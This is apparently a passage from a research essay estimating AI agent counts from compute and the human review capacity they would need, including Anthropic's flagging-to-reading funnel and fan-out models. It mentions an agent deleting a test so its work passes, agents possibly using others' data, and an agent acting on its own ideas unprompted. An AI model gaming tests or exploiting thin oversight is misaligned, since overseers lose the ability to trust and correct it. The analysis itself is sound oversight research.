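The two sides differ most over how much people need to check. Reading 50 transcripts a week may be enough if serious problems are rare, the AI reviewer ranks them near the top, and other defences contain the ones it misses. If the AI reviewer misses the same things as the agents and a single failure could do lasting damage, people would also have to read cases that no AI has flagged. Nobody has established how many.

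## How many agents computing capacity could run, and how many readers they would need

Every estimate of how many agents could run at once comes down to one division:

agents = computing power available / computing power per agent

Published estimates of how many AI agents computing capacity could run range from about 100,000 to several hundred million, partly because they count different things. Some count copies of a model running at the same moment, while others count digital workers. One digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much as one person does in a working day, on tasks AI can already do.

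### Reusing the machines that trained the model

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends the same machines can run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate of this kind in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips carry out. He assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ a second to run:

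10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky called this a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. But he assumed a running cost one-tenth of the central estimate in the report he drew on, which would have given 30 million copies.

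Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to an existing model, GPT-4. He estimated that training it took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Generating one token takes about two operations for each of a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He estimated that GPT-4 had 500 billion parameters, so each token would take about 10¹² operations. On these estimates, the computers that trained GPT-4 could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

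The size of the model matters less here than it seems to. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token the model learns from, and running takes two for each token it writes. Machines that trained a model on D tokens can therefore write 3D tokens in the same time, however large the model is:

copies = 3 × D / (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

Davidson's figures imply about 10 trillion training tokens, and the formula gives 300,000 again. The result depends mostly on how much text a developer trained on and how fast, which is an odd basis for estimating how many agents it can run.

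Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the number. Replacing 10³⁰ with 10²⁶ in Karnofsky's calculation lowers the result from 300 million copies to about 32,000.

That would be a very bad estimate of what Anthropic could run. The research organisation Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives Anthropic about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At 30% of full speed, a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 20,000 of them, under 2% of the total. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*,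 points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more. Even a run ten times as large would have left more than four-fifths of the hardware free.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If that continues, the size of a training run will be an even poorer guide to the number of agents. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, mostly avoids this problem in *The Adolescence of Technology* by starting from the size of whole computing clusters. He expects the machines that train a model to be able to run millions of instances by about 2027, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

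### Comparing chips with brains

Instead of asking what a copy of a particular model costs to run, one can ask how much computing a human brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match a brain's performance, given the right software. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used for running models performed about 10²⁵ operations a day:

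10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 workers. Its preferred estimate of 7 million is 70 times larger, not around 500 times as it states. The gap narrows further if both figures use the same working day. The calculation above assumes each brain works for 24 hours, but a digital worker works for eight, so 10²⁵ operations would cover about 350,000 human workdays. Some people who have studied the question prefer an estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second for the brain, which would raise the result to 3.5 million.

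So the two methods may be consistent. But the brain figure is uncertain by at least a factor of ten and leaves out what is known about the models companies actually run, so it is best used as a rough check.

### Counting tokens

Epoch AI reached its 7 million by comparing what models write with what a person gets through in a day:

digital workers = tokens written per day / tokens per human workday

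Epoch AI estimated the numerator of this fraction, OpenAI's daily token output, in two ways. The first started from computing capacity. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in the autumn of 2025 and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their full speed, so Epoch AI put the total at 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so it could write between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate started from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for customers who reached the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. The median of the combined estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

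Google's figure of 35 trillion tokens a day very likely includes its models' input as well as their output, and the input is usually much larger. The comparison with Google's figure, which Epoch AI found somewhat reassuring, is therefore weaker than it looks.

The number of tokens in a person's workday is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would cover 80 million digital workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On software tasks set by METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion would cover only 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

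Combining these approaches gave the median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday, near the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the figure for thinking speed seems to have had little effect on the median.

The next table shows how much the answer changes when one assumption goes from one end of its range to the other and the rest stay fixed.

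| Assumption | Range | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that match a human workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |
| Share of full speed the chips reach | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| Operations per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 |
| OpenAI's total H100 equivalents | 0.8 to 1.4 million | 1.75 |

The biggest uncertainty is how much AI output equals a day of human work, which varies by task, so better information about chips would barely narrow the interval. If human thought is counted in tokens, GPT-5 could translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person would use, but it might need many more than a person to debug a program.

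Seven million digital workers are also equivalent to 7 million people only on tasks the model can complete. More running time would not have let GPT-5 do the others. Models have since learned to do much more, so the term "digital worker" covers a wider range of work than it did in 2025.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about how AI might overtake people, came with a hardware forecast called *Compute Forecast*. In it, Dean (2025) expected that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company would run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of the company's computing power.

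Those figures come from Dean's summary. His detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies each generating 430 tokens a second, less than half the summary's total. That is 22 trillion tokens a day, close to what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was already generating for all its users in the autumn of 2025. At 2.7 million tokens per workday, it would be about 8 million digital workers. Dean assumed that a token from a superintelligent model would be worth far more than one from GPT-5.

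The number of copies is partly the company's choice. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve many copies at once. Running more copies therefore produces more text overall, but each copy writes more slowly. Dean calculated that 1,000 of the specialised chips he expected in 2027 could, at the extremes, run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

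The total number of tokens is a better measure of how much people have to read than the number of agents. If a company switched from the first arrangement to the second, the number of agents would fall by a factor of 440, but the text they wrote would fall only by a factor of about 15. The company's ratio of agents to people would look much better, but each agent would write 30 times as much, and a person assigned to follow one could not keep up.

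Dean's hardware forecast was very nearly right. He expected the world to have 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were operating. His training forecast was much less accurate. He expected the leading company to finish a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations in February 2026, at least 40 times what Anthropic used for most of that year's Claude models. This error has little effect on his count of copies, which depends on the total hardware and the share devoted to running research agents.

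### What the 2026 figures change

OpenAI's capacity has grown since Epoch AI made its estimate. By the end of 2025 the company was using about 1.74 million H100 equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), split roughly evenly between running models and research. Replacing the 480,000 in Epoch AI's estimate with 870,000, half of the new total, raises the median from 7 million digital workers to about 13 million. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their capacity again during 2026. If OpenAI did, and still used half for running models, it would end the year with enough for about 51 million digital workers.

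The estimate of 7 million is therefore out of date, even if its other assumptions are right. The updated figures still assume GPT-5's cost per token and number of tokens per task, and OpenAI's newer models will differ on both. The original interval was already wide, and scaling it up gives a range of 3 million to 2 billion.

OpenAI's chip count is fairly reliable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling shows roughly how many chips that could run. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gives 1.64 million, close to the main estimate. Anthropic's count is less certain because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, guessed at Anthropic's power supply.

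Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes the whole world's supply instead of one company's. It asks how fast all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, could write text with Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose design is public. Take a rack of 72 chips serving n users at once, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The arithmetic takes 0.0015n seconds and moving data in and out of memory takes 0.869 + 0.0005n seconds. The rack can do both at the same time, so it needs whichever is longer:

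tokens per second = 1,000 × n / max(0.0015n, 0.869 + 0.0005n)

A rack serving one user produces about 1,150 tokens a second. With 869 users it produces about 667,000, and adding more users doesn't raise the total. An extra agent therefore costs little until the hardware is full. Real racks lose time in ways the formula leaves out, and Epoch AI settled on about 400,000 tokens a second after checking the formula against published tests.

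Agents usually work with far more text than 8,000 tokens, because at each step the model has to take in much of what has already happened. That uses up memory and arithmetic, so the supply falls steeply as the input gets longer. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed that users find acceptable. Dividing by 35 gives the number of agents that could be writing at any one moment:

| Input per request | Output of all Blackwell chips, tokens per second | Agents at 35 tokens per second |
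|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

An average coding request has about 25,000 tokens of input and long sessions run to several hundred thousand, so the lower two rows are the relevant ones for agents. Supply at a fixed model size grows about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, Nvidia's chips alone could run roughly 50 to 580 million agents by the end of 2026. The best closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so fewer copies of them would fit.

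An agent that writes 35 tokens a second all day produces about 3 million tokens, slightly more than the 2.7 million in a digital worker's day. The two units are close enough to use interchangeably in rough estimates, but the match is a coincidence and would not hold for a model that wrote faster or used fewer tokens for the same work.

These figures are estimates of how many agents computing capacity could run, not how many anyone does run. At about 15 digital workers per H100 equivalent, the 30,000 agents working inside Anthropic in August would need some 2,000 H100 equivalents, or less than 0.2% of what the company had eight months earlier. If its models took ten times as much computing power to run as GPT-5, the agents would still need under 2%. Anthropic also needs capacity to serve customers and run experiments, but it could clearly run many more internal agents.

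Unused capacity may not last, however. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed worldwide was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, and expected shortages and higher prices. A shortage would limit the number of agents, but companies would also be using nearly all their capacity, so capacity would become a much better guide to how many agents were running.

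### How many people it would take to read it all

Adults read ordinary English at about 238 words a minute. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours would get through 114,000 words, or about 152,000 tokens:

readers = tokens written per day × 0.75 / (238 × 60 × 8)

Reading 19 trillion tokens a day would take about 125 million people working seven days a week, or 175 million with weekends off. These figures are low, because transcripts are full of code and error messages, which are slow to read, and the formula leaves no time to check whether any of it is correct.

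A more modest plan would be to review each digital worker for one hour a week, about as long as a manager might spend catching up with a member of staff. For 7 million digital workers, that would take 200,000 reviewers working 35 hours a week. Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI companies employed about 10,000 people in total, a twentieth of that number.

An hour of review also covers a smaller share of a digital worker's output than of a person's. In that hour the reviewer could read 19,000 tokens, or 0.1% of the about 19 million that the digital worker writes in a week.

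The following table repeats both calculations with newer capacity figures, keeping 2.7 million tokens per workday throughout.

| Computing capacity | Tokens written per day | Digital workers | People needed to read everything | Reviewers needed for an hour a week each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | 19 trillion | 7 million | 125 million | 200,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 34 trillion | 13 million | 230 million | 360,000 |
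| OpenAI, end of 2026, if capacity quadrupled | 138 trillion | 51 million | 900 million | 1.5 million |
| All Blackwell chips, end of 2025, 128,000-token inputs | 43 trillion | 16 million | 280 million | 450,000 |
| All Blackwell chips, end of 2025, 25,000-token inputs | 520 trillion | 190 million | 3.4 billion | 5.5 million |

Reading everything was never possible, and by the last row it would take more than a third of everyone alive. The numbers in the final column are large but not absurd: 5.5 million reviewers would be nearly one in five of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. A society that badly wanted an hour of human attention for each digital worker could probably arrange it for a year or two, at enormous expense, but the reviewers would cover only about 0.1% of the work.

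The reading column overstates the work in one respect, because much of what OpenAI's models write answers a user's request, and that user reads at least some of it. Shared among a billion users, 19 trillion tokens a day would come to 19,000 each, or an hour's reading. Few people read that much from a chatbot, and much of the text is reasoning that users never see. But nobody would need to hire 125 million other people to check answers such as recipe suggestions and holiday plans.

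Figures from companies whose staff use AI heavily are more relevant to agents. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Most of those were input tokens, which count the same text many times because a model processes the earlier conversation again at every step. Excluding input, Epoch AI estimates that AI wrote around 1 million tokens per employee per day. A person would need six and a half working days to read one employee's daily output. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7. Reading that much would take 33 people a full working day.

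### If agents triple every year

Suppose a company reviews some share of its agents' work today. Its agents triple every year and its reviewers grow by 20%, which would be brisk hiring for most employers. If each agent writes as much as before and each reviewer reads as much as before, then

coverage after t years = coverage today × (1.2 / 3)ᵗ

Coverage falls to 40% of its starting level after one year, 16% after two, and about 6% after three, halving roughly every nine months. A company that started with ten reviewers would have 17 after three years but would need 270 to maintain its original coverage.

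Tripling every year is, if anything, a little slower than recent growth. If agents grew as fast as the world's capacity to run models, which rises 3.4-fold a year, coverage would fall to 4% of its starting level in three years. It would fall to under 3% at the fourfold growth of OpenAI's hardware, and to 0.2% at the tenfold growth in tokens processed. A company that doubled its reviewers every year while its agents tripled would still lose 70% of its coverage over three years.

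Growth this fast may not continue for three years. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI points out that their share can't keep rising indefinitely. If they held 20% and kept growing a third faster than the industry, they would have about 80% within five years. Total spending on AI hardware and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the industry to more than double its spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

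Only a severe slowdown in hardware growth would help reviewers much. If the number of agents doubled each year, coverage would still fall to 22% of its starting level in three years, and if the number grew by half each year, coverage would fall to 51%. More efficient models could also let a company run more agents on the same chips, so the number of agents could keep rising quickly for some time after the number of chips stopped growing.

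## How much agents do at AI companies and how much of it people read

Computing capacity limits how many agents a company could run, but companies may run far fewer. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on the agents their staff use, which are the best evidence so far of how much work one company's people have to oversee. Each company chose what to count, so similar figures can measure different things.

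### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents running at any one time. The count leaves out agents that work for the company's lawyers, accountants and sales staff, and all agents that customers run. Dividing it by 3,500 employees gives the eight or nine agents per employee mentioned earlier. But the agent count is from August and the employee count is from October, and Anthropic had tripled in size over the previous year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the company's workforce study. Anthropic probably had fewer than 3,000 employees in August, so the true ratio may have been closer to ten.

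The six-to-one ratio of hours that Wilmers and colleagues give in that study covers only interactive agents, the ones an employee directs. 华尔街见闻 notes that it leaves out groups of agents that work entirely on their own. The count of 30,000 presumably includes them. If that many agents run day and night, the ratio of hours is much higher than six:

agent hours per week = 30,000 × 168 = 5.04 million

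employee hours per week = 3,500 × 40 = 140,000

5.04 million / 140,000 = 36

By this estimate, interactive agents account for only about a sixth of the hours agents run. The estimate is rough, and 36 is too high if "at any one time" refers to a busy afternoon rather than the average over a week. Still, six is probably a serious underestimate of how many hours agents run at Anthropic for each hour its people work.

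### From 100,000 flags to 50 readings

The earlier estimate of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week comes from dividing the 100,000 or so that Anthropic's monitors flag by the share they flag, which is one or two in every thousand:

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million

100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

| Stage | Transcripts per week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50 to 100 million | 100% |
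| AI monitors flag | about 100,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| People read | about 50 | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

The last row is less exact than it looks, because Pistillo and colleagues took the number of flags and the number of readings from different Anthropic documents, and the number of readings is approximate ("on the order of 50"). Even if people read 100 transcripts in a busy week, coverage would be no better than one in 500,000.

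Even among flagged transcripts, people read only one in 2,000. Reading them all would take 833 reviewers at 120 a week each, the rate in the earlier example. That is nearly a quarter of Anthropic's staff, which helps explain why AI sorts the flags before anyone sees them. The 50 that people read are supposed to be the most worrying, so "one in a million" describes how much of the agents' ordinary work people see, not the chance that a serious problem reaches someone.

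### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents there had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The August figure includes sub-agents' running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, and covers most of the coding agents in use.

OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Their use of agents varies widely. In August the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of computing power a day at the prices customers pay, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. By November some were using up to $23,000 worth (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The average of three agent workdays is therefore a poor guide to the heaviest users, who have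 the most output to check.

By November the ratio had risen to 5.7, nearly double its level three months earlier. At that pace it would grow about elevenfold in a year. The example at the end of the previous section assumed that agents triple each year while the number of reviewers grows by 20%. If agents grew elevenfold instead, coverage would fall to about a tenth of its starting level in one year. But one three-month interval is weak evidence of a trend, and August may have been unusually quiet, since OpenAI was then restricting much of its research after the Hugging Face break-in.

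OpenAI's 5.7 and Anthropic's six are close mostly by coincidence. Anthropic's figure is for the whole company. For its research organisation alone, the ratio was 19 in August, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary of the workforce study on a Korean developers' forum. The ratio for OpenAI's research organisation was 3.1 that month. Anthropic's researchers may have used agents six times as heavily. But if Anthropic's hours include the 80% of session time that agents spend waiting for people, and OpenAI's do not, Anthropic's ratio falls to 3.8 and the two research organisations are nearly level.

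OpenAI's reporting also implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding transcripts went forward for review. That is 10 to 200 times the share that people read at Anthropic, but 10 to 200 times smaller than the share Anthropic's monitors flag, so it may describe a stage between automated flagging and human reading. Pistillo and colleagues treat these transcripts as cases for human review, but a transcript sent to a reviewer may go unread. The workload also depends on how many transcripts the agents produce. If OpenAI's agents produced a million coding transcripts a week, reviewers would receive 10 to 100 of them. At 50 million a week, reviewers would receive 500 to 5,000, enough to occupy between 4 and 42 people.

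### Why six workdays and one in a million can both be true

At a ratio of six agent workdays per person, people could review a sixth of what agents do only if everyone spent the whole day reviewing and read transcripts as fast as agents produced them. The next table uses Anthropic's figures to account for the work that people don't review. It uses the estimate of 36 agent hours, which includes agents working on their own, and assumes that reviewers read four transcripts an hour, so 50 transcripts a week take 12.5 hours.

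| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Agent hours to hours worked by all employees | 36 |
| Hours worked by all employees to hours of dedicated review | 11,200 |
| Transcripts an agent produces in an hour to transcripts a reviewer reads in an hour | 2.5 to 5 |
| All three multiplied: transcripts produced for each one read | 1 to 2 million |

The assumed reading speed doesn't affect the total, because if reviewers read half as fast, the last ratio would double and the one above it would halve.

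Agents' speed and numbers explain little of the gap. The largest factor by far is the ratio of all the hours employees work to the hours they spend on dedicated review. Anthropic could change that ratio right away by assigning more people to review. A hundred full-time reviewers would read 16,000 transcripts a week at the assumed speed, raising coverage about 320-fold, to between 0.016% and 0.032%. Even if all 3,500 employees dropped their other work and read transcripts for 40 hours a week, they would read 560,000 a week, or about 1% of all transcripts at most.

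Coverage also depends on what counts as one transcript. If the 30,000 agents produce all 50 to 100 million transcripts, each agent completes one every three to six minutes. Many of these are probably short subtasks that one agent gives another, so what a user considers one task could produce dozens of transcripts. If the user carefully checked the final result without opening any of them, the company could correctly count the task as reviewed and all its transcripts as unread.

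### What users could read

There are far more users than dedicated reviewers, and each user has far less to cover. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports Wilmers and colleagues' estimates of how long employees in different departments would need to read everything their agents write in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of output readable in 40 hours |
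|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | all |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | all |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

An engineer could not read everything her agents produce in a week, even if she read for all 168 hours. If she spent 10 hours of a 40-hour week reading, she would get through about 2% of it. That is tens of thousands of times the share that dedicated reviewers read.

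The 424 hours, which correspond to 8.5 million tokens, probably cover only part of what Anthropic's agents write. If each of the 3,500 employees had agents that wrote that much, the total would be about 30 billion tokens a week, or only 300 to 600 for each transcript on the internal platform. An agent can write that many tokens in under 20 seconds. Either most transcripts contain very little text, or much of the text comes from agents working on their own, and no particular user may feel responsible for reading it.

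Users also have more text to read. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the median user in its research department was generating 56 times as much output as in November 2025. A researcher who had just enough time to read everything in November could have read under 2% of June's output in the same time. In OpenAI's legal department, where use grew 13-fold, the equivalent share would be about 8%. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that technical staff at Anthropic who don't manage anyone now spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago, so they may have less time to read.

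How much users read is unknown, though there are a few indirect signs that they pay attention. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They were following the work closely enough to redirect it, although a glance at one error message can be enough for that. At Anthropic, the share of interactive sessions that employees devote to managing agents and building tools for them rose from 10% to 22%. Some of that time goes to oversight, but some goes to setting up agents that sort other agents' requests or review their output, which lets people read less. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. An agent that sorts requests by urgency would help that engineer, but it would also determine which ones she saw first.

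*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code that people wrote. This is reassuring if people read both kinds with similar care. If they read the agents' code less carefully, they would notice fewer of its faults, which could keep the rate from rising even if the code had more of them. A company could find out more by recording which changes users opened before accepting them, and for how long. Users may not read everything they open, but such records would set an upper limit on how much they read.

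### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the extreme case of agents writing more than people could read. In 88 hours, each of the 10,000 or so agents wrote about 13 million tokens, or 41 a second, nearly eight times as fast as a person reads. Keeping up with them would have taken about 78,000 people reading without a break. One person would need thousands of years to read it all, but someone who read one token in a million, roughly Anthropic's coverage, would finish in seven hours.

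People could trust the answer without reading most of this because of a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. It doesn't matter how the agents found the proof or how many dead ends they explored. People still have to read the statement the agents proved, along with its definitions, to make sure it is the original problem and not an easier one that resembles it. That is usually only a few pages, which a mathematician can read very carefully.

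Few kinds of work allow a check this strong. A computer can also run a software project's tests, but they can't reveal that an agent has deleted one of them, as in the coding task described at the beginning. A proof checker is harder to satisfy by accident or by cheating because people can fix the statement in advance and compare it with the final version in a few minutes. Tests can give some of the same protection if agents have no permission to change them, but passing them shows only that the code works in the cases somebody thought to test. Nobody can write a formal statement of what would make a good research plan or a fair summary of a contract.

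A proof checker cannot determine whether the agents used another researcher's data, which OpenAI could not rule out. To find out, an investigator would start with records of which files and websites the agents had opened. These are far shorter than the full 130 billion tokens, which would be impractical to read and shouldn't need to be. Machine-checked results therefore remove most of the reading that people would do to judge the quality of the work, but people still need to check the agents' conduct as much as before.

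### Hundreds or thousands of agents per person

Executives at companies that sell AI describe much higher ratios than the company-wide averages. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent and leads the team behind it, said in June that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning and that on some days he managed thousands or tens of thousands. He explained that the agents start other agents, and that another copy of Claude now usually writes the instructions (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*). A year and a half earlier, he said, a developer ran one copy in one window.

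Someone with 300 agents could give each one 96 seconds of an eight-hour day. With 10,000, each would get under three seconds. So "managing" them must mean setting a goal, letting the agents divide up the work and looking at what comes back, rather than reading what they do. Cherny added that Claude Code now does its own security review and that he often wakes to find it has already acted on its own ideas.

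His largest number is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's count. Two months after he spoke, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering across the whole company at any one time. If he had 10,000 or more running at once, that would be a third or more of the later total. He may have had exceptional days, or he may have been counting every sub-agent that ran during the day. If each sub-agent ran for five minutes, he could get through 10,000 in eight hours with about 100 running at a time, though that would still be a remarkable number for one person to direct.

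Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has pictured a workplace with 100 agents for every employee. If each agent wrote 2.7 million tokens a day, the equivalent of a digital worker's day, an employee who did nothing but read could read about 0.06% of their output.

Cherny and Huang both have a commercial interest in high numbers, because Anthropic sells access to the agents and Nvidia sells the chips they run on. Cherny's account may still be accurate, since he describes his own working day, but he uses the product more intensively than almost anyone. His day shows how many agents one expert can start, but it is a poor guide to how many a typical employee runs or anyone can supervise. Huang was describing a future he envisions, so his figure isn't a measurement.

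### Running time and results

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays measures how long agents run, not how many discoveries, successful experiments or better models they produce, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. Many readers took the figure to mean that OpenAI's researchers were getting three times as much done, but OpenAI itself warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures. Agents can spend hours on an approach that fails or repeat another agent's work. In OpenAI's November results, agents finished only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, according to Udinmwen.

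Anthropic's figures also show how far running time and results can diverge. By August, when the ratio of interactive hours was six, its engineers were submitting about five times as many code changes per person as in December. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises this as development going around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The research agents probably contributed to the doubling, but outsiders can't judge how much because the version METR published leaves out evidence they would need.

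A twofold gain is a good reason to doubt that agents are replacing researchers at anything like the rate that 36 agent hours for every human hour suggests. It is less reassuring about oversight, because an agent that spends a day on a failed experiment has still run commands, used passwords and changed files, and any of those actions could have done harm. If half of all agents' work were useless, people would have half as many results to assess, but they would still need to check everything the agents did. Idle time adds nothing to check, because an agent doesn't write or do anything while it waits for an answer. The number of actions agents take and the amount of text they write are therefore better measures of the load on overseers than running time or research progress.

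## How many agents one person can check well

The load on overseers depends on how much agents write and do, and on how much one person can handle. Engineers were studying how much one person can handle with robots long before AI agents existed. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person could operate at once. The formula also works for agents, but it estimates how many machines a person can keep busy, which is easier than checking their work.

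### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The simplest example in Olsen and Goodrich's paper is a robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is the time it takes to reach the obstacle. Interaction time is how long the user then spends getting it going again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and hard to time. The number of machines one person can keep going is the fan-out:

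fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other machines the user can attend to while this one runs, and the 1 is the machine itself.

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes on its own, and its user then needs 5 minutes to check the result and set the next task. The fan-out is 20 / 5 + 1 = 5. While one agent works, she can deal with four others and get back to the first just as it finishes.

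A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its fan-out rises even though it reaches its target no sooner. A user can also raise the fan-out by checking less. If she spends one minute on each result instead of five, the formula gives 21 agents, even if a minute is too short to find a mistake. A large number of agents per person can therefore result from hasty review as well as from capable agents.

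Short neglect times have kept the number of agents per person small in many workplaces. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step takes 30 seconds, ten steps take five minutes, and a user who needs five minutes for each check can keep only two such agents running.

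### Why the real number is lower

The formula assumes that each agent finishes just as the user becomes free. In practice, two agents will sometimes finish together, and one has to wait. In the next table, work still averages 20 minutes and checking 5 minutes, but both vary randomly, as in a standard queueing model.

| Agents the user runs | Working at any moment | Waiting for her | Average wait before a check |
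|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 16 minutes |

With perfect timing, she would always be checking one of the five agents while the other four worked. An average of 3.2 are working with realistic timing. Adding three more agents raises that average by only 0.7, because she is already busy most of the time, and no number of agents could raise it above four.

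Olsen and Goodrich expected a plateau like this. They suggested measuring fan-out by adding robots until the team stops improving. A quicker way, they said, is to give a user more robots than she can handle and count at intervals how many are working effectively. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood rearranged the equation to calculate the effort each interaction takes. If a user keeps five robots active on average and each can run for 60 seconds alone, an interaction must take 60 / (5 − 1) = 15 seconds, including thinking time that a stopwatch would miss.

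Another method is to measure how much free time a person has while operating one robot. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, look at how people could use this time to manage more robots. In an earlier experiment, Crandall had people do mental arithmetic while steering a robot from a distance. They completed many more sums when the robot was more autonomous. The experiment had few participants, and sums are probably easier to switch to than a second robot, because a person can start a new sum without remembering what happened earlier.

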